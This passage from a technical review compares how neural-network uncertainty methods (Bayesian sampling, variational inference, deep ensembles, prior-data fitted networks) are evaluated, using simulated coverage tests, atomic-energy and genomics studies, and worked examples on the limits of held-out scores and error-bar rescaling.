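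So they also constructed 1,000 settings that fit the training data equally well and differed by more than swapped or rescaled units. These settings gave clearly different predictions, even where the random draws had produced a single peak. The predictive variance did not shrink when the numbers of inputs, hidden units and training examples grew in proportion, and it increased in the cases they plotted.

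Several peaks matter because the mean can fall between them. With two equally probable solutions at 0.10 and 0.30, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, hardly any plausible prediction is near the mean of 0.20. The interval within one standard deviation of the combined distribution on either side of the mean contains 54% of the probability, compared with 68% for a Gaussian. A histogram of the retrained networks' predictions would show the two groups, so anyone who retrains should look at the individual predictions before reducing them to one number.

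We don't know how common such peaks are in practice. Fisher and Marzouk note that with a continuous prior, other weight settings might fill the gaps and leave a single broad peak. An approximation around one solution would still be too narrow. The result about variance has a weaker basis, because the constructed settings depend on the training outcomes. Before seeing the data, nobody would choose a prior that puts all its probability on those settings.

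### Networks trained to imitate a posterior

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, by Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (October 2026), concerns a different way to avoid sampling. A prior-data fitted network trains on very many synthetic data sets drawn from a prior. It learns to take a whole data set as input and predict new cases in one step. An ideal network would reproduce the Bayesian predictions for that prior exactly.

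Hülskamp and colleagues compared the trained network's predictions with those from long-run sampling on problems small enough to sample this way. They generated the outcomes from a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of 16 units and ran 24 chains for each data set. The trained network's predictions were very close to the sampled ones, though sampling remained slightly better. The gap was largest for data set sizes that had been rare in training.

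For realistic priors, no reference for the posterior exists, so researchers compared independently trained networks with one another. More training data steadily reduced the ordinary statistical error, but much of the disagreement between networks remained. In one series, the share of predictions on which two networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%.

They then tried three ways of averaging over the weights on 30 real data sets. With 1,000 examples per data set, plain ensembles of four or eight networks improved the log score by 1.7% to 3.1% over their average member. Variational inference around a single network gained between 0.2% and 2.5%, with the largest gain for the smallest network. With 10,000 examples, more than the networks had seen in training, ensembles still gained 1.8% to 2.8%, while variational inference gained nothing. Starting a sampling chain from each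 ensemble member added at most another 0.4%. So plain ensembles gave most of the gain available from these methods, in line with what Jordahn and colleagues found for large ensembles.

The study does not show that the ensemble's spread has the right size. Synthetic training data are unlimited, so an ordinary posterior over the weights would become ever narrower. Hülskamp and colleagues had to choose an effective number of examples to keep it at a useful width. They also use an identity that makes clear what disagreement can reveal. If p is the correct distribution, q₁ to q_K are the members' predictions and q̄ is their average, then

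(1/K) Σₖ KL(p‖qₖ) = KL(p‖q̄) + Δ,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a prediction is from p. The term Δ is the gain from averaging, and it vanishes if the members agree. The other term on the right is the error of the average itself. Disagreement between the members gives no information about that error, however many networks one trains.

### Close to the posterior, but far from the truth

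A posterior depends on the chosen prior and model, so sampling it perfectly does not guarantee accurate predictions. In the 2021 experiment, HMC was the most accurate method on ordinary photographs, at 89.6% compared with 88.5% for the deep ensemble. On corrupted photographs its accuracy fell to 70.9%, level with a single network and well below the ensemble's 77.0%. One mini-batch sampler agreed with HMC on 80.9% of the corrupted photographs and was right on 76.4%, while a simpler sampler agreed with HMC less often (78.0%) but was right more often (78.8%).

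The reason may be the posterior's extra width in directions that the training photographs don't constrain. This width has little effect on predictions for ordinary photographs. But noise or blur may make the predictions depend on those directions, and the posterior samples then add random contributions to the logits. Consistent with this, Izmailov and colleagues found that an artificially narrowed posterior performed much better on noisy photographs.

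HMC's average predictions were also underconfident on ordinary photographs, where the deep ensemble and variational inference had the best calibration. An error bar that matched the sampled posterior could therefore be too wide, and further from the actual errors than one that did not match it.

The choice of prior seemed to matter little for inputs like the training data. Izmailov and colleagues varied the prior's width over a large range without much effect on accuracy. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed one changed accuracy on film reviews only from 86.6% to 86.9%. But these tests measured average predictions on such inputs. They provide little evidence about error bars in poorly constrained regions, where the prior has the most influence.

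## Tests against known answers and held-out data

Besides comparing error bars with each other, researchers test them against the true answer when the data are simulated. With real data they don't know the true answer, so they use held-out outcomes, which contain noise.

*How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression? (2021)* argues for simulations because, without knowing the true function and noise level, one can test only the total uncertainty of a prediction, not the epistemic part. The proposed test simulates new outcomes many times and records how often the interval contains the truth at each input. Averaging over inputs can hide errors that cancel. For example, 90% intervals that contain the truth every time at half of the inputs and 80% of the time at the other half still have an average coverage of 90%.

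### Coverage in simulated experiments

Ries, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the quality of uncertainty quantification enabled deep learning models*, generated 100 data sets from the curve

y = 0.5x − 8x² − x³ + 2x⁴ + ε,

where the noise ε has a standard deviation of 1. They kept a block of inputs in the middle out of the training data. Their networks had one hidden layer of 2 to 40 units, and they computed 90% intervals with HMC, variational inference, deep ensembles and bootstrap ensembles. Each ensemble had 100 members. As a benchmark, they used a least-squares fit that knew the form of the curve.

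The benchmark's intervals contained about 90% of the outcomes. The HMC intervals tended to contain more than 90% near the training data, and also in the gap when the networks had at least ten hidden units. Both kinds of ensemble had extremely low coverage.

That low coverage doesn't show that the ensembles' spread was too small. Ries and colleagues counted how often the intervals contained a noisy outcome. Their Bayesian model has a noise term, but they don't say whether they added noise to the ensemble intervals. They probably did not, because the ensemble intervals were narrower than the benchmark's, and someone who knew the curve exactly would still need an interval about 3.3 wide to contain 90% of the outcomes. Even a perfect confidence interval would do badly in this test, for the same reason as in Edeling and Coveney's sine-wave test.

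The ensemble intervals also hardly widened in the gap, which surprised the researchers in the case of the bootstrap. The variational intervals had a fairly constant width too, as one would expect with independent weights. Missing noise cannot explain this weakness, because the noise is the same everywhere and an interval should widen in the gap whether or not it includes noise.

A classification test in the same study avoids the question of noise. The researchers drew points in a plane from two classes with known distributions, so they could check whether each interval contained the true probability. The networks had three layers, again with 2 to 40 units each. HMC had almost exactly 90% coverage with more than two units per layer. The bootstrap reached 90% with five units per layer but fell below it in larger networks. Deep ensembles and variational inference were well below 90%. The shortfall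 for deep ensembles is real but expected, since their members all train on the same data.

HMC achieved good coverage with intervals that widened as the networks grew, until they were too wide to be useful in practice. In the regression test, the average width in the gap reached 27.4 with 40 hidden units, about eight times the width needed to cover the noise alone. The prior is a likely cause. If the prior on each output weight doesn't depend on network size, the prior variance of the output grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, and the gap contains no data to reduce it.

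For this curve, such an interval is far too wide. But a posterior should have the right coverage on average over curves drawn from its prior, and this polynomial may be much smoother than most of them. A fairer test varies the true answer. Meriot, Semelin and Cornu (2024), in *Comparison of Bayesian inference methods using the Loreli II database*, did this for a Bayesian network that estimates the properties of early galaxies from radio signals. Over many simulated signals with different true properties, the errors in the centre and width of its distributions were below 25% of a standard deviation. They did not compare the network with retrained ones.

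### A pendulum with calculable noise

Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, chose a problem in which a formula gives the correct error bar for every case. A network estimates the gravitational acceleration g from simulated measurements of a pendulum's length L and ten measurements of its period T, using

g = 4π²L/T².

The length has 2% noise, and each period has relative noise ν, which varies from one pendulum to the next. Standard error propagation then gives the relative uncertainty of g as approximately

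√(0.02² + (2ν)²/10).

The researchers trained on 90,000 pendulums and compared deep ensembles, variational inference and a version of dropout that stays on during prediction. When ν ranged from 1% to 5%, the correct relative uncertainty ranged from about 2.1% to 3.7%, but each method predicted the same relative uncertainty for every pendulum. With ν up to 10%, the ensemble and dropout began to follow the formula, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.83, while the variational network still predicted a constant. With ν up to 20%, the correlations were 0.84 for both the ensemble and dropout, and 0.76 for the variational network.

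Caldeira and Nord warn that a calibration test can miss this failure. Suppose the correct standard deviation is 2% for half of the pendulums and 4% for the other half, and a network predicts 2.84% for all of them. Its intervals contain the truth 84% of the time in the first half and 52% in the second, which averages to the ideal 68%.

The formula covers only the noise in the measurements, so it cannot be used to check the size of the epistemic error bar. The researchers could check only whether that error bar grows outside the training range. It grew for the ensemble and the variational network, but much too slowly. The training values of g lay between 5 and 15 m/s², and no method ever predicted a value much above 15. The error at a true value of 20 is therefore about 5, while the epistemic error bars in their plot are no larger than about 0.5. All the networks make the same mistake there,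 so the spread of their predictions does not reflect it.

### Energies of crystals and molecules

With real data, researchers usually compare methods by their scores on held-out examples. In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) did this for networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Their main data set had 7,815 titanium dioxide structures. They held out 781 for testing and trained once on 6,330 and once on 1,265. They also used QM7, a collection of 7,165 small organic molecules.

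Each ensemble had five members. One variational method used an independent Gaussian for each weight. The other, called radial, multiplied all the random deviations by one shared random length, so the deviations varied together in size. For both methods, the error bar was the standard deviation over 20 draws of the weights.

The log score in the table is the average of

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²),

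where μ is the prediction, σ its error bar and y the correct value. Lower is better. The calibration error compares the intended and actual coverage over many interval widths, and is zero for perfect calibration. Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

| Training data | Method | Typical error (root mean square) | Average error bar | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
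| Titanium dioxide, full | Ensemble | 9 | 11 | −4.2 | 0.10 |
| | Independent weights | 39 | 41 | −2.9 | 0.13 |
| | Radial | 38 | 21 | −2.2 | 0.06 |
| Titanium dioxide, reduced | Ensemble | 291 | 46 | −3.3 | 0.20 |
| | Independent weights | 259 | 115 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| | Radial | 466 | 45 | 58 | 0.05 |
| QM7 | Ensemble | 15.2 | 12 | −4.3 | 0.14 |
| | Independent weights | 13.3 | 6 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| | Radial | 13.0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

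The ensemble had the best log score every time. Farris and colleagues conclude that it also had the best calibration, but on titanium dioxide the radial network had the lowest calibration error with both amounts of data. The Bayesian networks had smaller root-mean-square errors than the ensemble on QM7. With the reduced data, the network with independent weights also had a smaller error than the ensemble on energies, and both Bayesian networks had smaller errors on the forces between atoms (1.65 and 1.43 electronvolts per ångström, against 2.64 for the ensemble). These rankings are not very stable. When the researchers trained on energies alone, with the full data, the ensemble had the lowest calibration error, at 0.05, compared with 0.19 for the radial network.

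With the reduced data, the radial network had the best calibration but by far the worst log score. A few structures could account for this. If eight of the 781 test structures had errors of about 4,600 and error bars of about 43, they alone would produce a root-mean-square error of 466 and add about 60 to the log score. They would hardly affect the calibration error, because a calibration test counts a miss by 100 error bars the same as a narrow miss.

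In a rough comparison of averages, the variational error bars were two to four times as wide as the ensemble's spread with the full titanium dioxide data, but only a third to a half as wide on QM7. The two methods clearly disagreed, even though the researchers tuned the prior and posterior scales of the variational networks on validation data for each task.

The reference energies come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which contain little random noise, so these scores test the epistemic error bar more directly than most. But they still depend on the prediction's accuracy. The ensemble's prediction is the average of five networks, while its error bar is the spread of single networks. If five networks scattered independently around the truth with a standard deviation of 11, their average would have a typical error of about 5. The actual error was 9, so the networks probably shared a further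 error of roughly 7 or 8, which makes the close match between 9 and 11 partly luck.

### Genes, labels and rare cells

In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) instead changed the training data in a known way and checked whether the error bars changed in response. They compared ensembles of ten networks, variational inference with independent weights, and dropout during prediction. The tasks were to predict which proteins bind to simulated DNA and real RNA sequences, and to identify four types of cell from their gene activity. They repeated everything with five random seeds and aimed to train the methods to similar accuracy, although the variational networks did not always reach it.

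On most of the sequence tasks, the methods ranked predictions by uncertainty in fairly similar orders. The median rank correlations (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones) were between 0.51 and 0.78. On the clean simulated data, any two methods shared 71 to 80 of the 100 sequences they ranked most uncertain for each protein. As in Nilsen and colleagues' comparison with bootstrap networks, part of this agreement probably comes from the factor p(1 − p). These measures also compare only the ordering of the error bars, not their size.

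In one test, Saran and colleagues cut the number of examples of one cell type from 2,673 to 587. The median error bar for that type became about 49 times as wide with variational inference and 2.3 times as wide with the ensemble, and stayed the same with dropout. They count the large increase in favour of the variational network. But by the counting rule for yes-or-no outcomes, the error bar on the logit should widen by a factor of about √(2673/587) ≈ 2.1, which is much closer to the ensemble's result. The rule is only a rough guide here, because their error bars are on probabilities, and the width of those also changes when the predicted probability moves away from 0 or 1.

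Their RNA test has a similar problem. They kept the number of examples of the rarest protein almost constant and added many examples of the other two. The variational error bars widened for the rare protein, which the researchers regard as the expected response, while the ensemble's narrowed for all three. But in the linear models of Williams and colleagues, adding data never widens an error bar. Although a classifier need not follow that rule exactly, the ensemble's narrower error bars are not obviously wrong.

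The calibration results show that such scores may be a poor measure of disagreement between networks. On the cell data, the ensemble was right about 99% of the time but gave its chosen class an average probability of only 0.75. The variational network's calibration was nearly perfect. Saran and colleagues attribute the ensemble's low confidence to disagreement between its members on cells that all of them classify correctly. That can't be the full explanation, because the ensemble's probability is the average of its members' probabilities, so on those cells the members must give the correct class a probability of about 0.75 on average. Ten identical networks that all gave 0.75 would have the same calibration error and no spread.

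### What a score on held-out data can detect

Most scores on held-out data measure the whole prediction, and the epistemic error bar is often a small part of it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the correct epistemic error bar is 0.1. The total standard deviation is then √1.01 ≈ 1.005. If a method doubles the epistemic error bar to 0.2, the total rises only to 1.02. Coverage of the 68% interval increases from 68.3% to 69.0%, and the expected log score gets worse by 0.0002. It would take about 37,000 test examples for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

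A better average prediction, or a better estimate of the noise, can easily outweigh such a difference. So an ensemble can have a better log score than a Bayesian network without having a more accurate epistemic error bar, and two methods with the same score can have different error bars.

The problem is worse in poorly constrained regions, because a test set drawn like the training set contains few examples from them. If 1% of the test examples come from such a region, and the error bars there are so wide that every interval contains the outcome, overall coverage rises from 68.3% to 68.6%. With 1,000 test examples, chance changes the measured coverage by about 1.5 percentage points. An overestimate like the one in the muon test could therefore go unnoticed in a good calibration plot.

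To find where the error bars are wrong, researchers have to group the test examples by the size of the error bar or the density of the training data, and check each group separately. To check the epistemic part of the error bar, they also need the true function or outcomes with very little noise.

### Rescaling on validation data

If the error bars are too wide or too narrow overall, a simple correction is to multiply them all by a constant c. With Gaussian errors, the value that gives the best log score on a set of validation examples is

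c² = average of (y − μ)²/σ².

For classifiers, the usual equivalent is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant chosen on validation data. This changes the confidence of the predictions but not the predicted class. Gillis and Trappenberg write that such corrections require almost no extra work and are effective for inputs like the training data. They add that these corrections become less reliable when the inputs change, and contain no information about epistemic uncertainty.

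A constant factor can repair an error that is the same everywhere. It cannot repair one that depends on the input. Suppose that the error bars are correct for 95% of the validation examples and three times too wide for the other 5%. Then

c² = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1/9 ≈ 0.956,

so c ≈ 0.98. Rescaling makes the correct error bars 2% too narrow and leaves the others 2.9 times too wide.

Rescaling error bars by a fitted factor c can also mix noise into the epistemic uncertainty. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the epistemic error bar is 0.1, fitting c to noisy outcomes gives a factor of about 10. The rescaled bar is then a good prediction interval for typical inputs. But at an unusual input where the epistemic error bar is 0.3, the rescaled bar is 3.0, while the correct total of noise and epistemic uncertainty is only 1.04. Avoiding this requires either estimating the noise separately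 or fitting c to the spread of retrained networks instead of to the outcomes.

A correction factor that varies with the size of the error bar could in principle correct an excess that appears only at large relative uncertainties, but estimating it requires validation examples with large error bars. Ten such examples determine the factor only to within about 22%, and it applies to other sparse regions only if the error bars there are wrong by the same amount.
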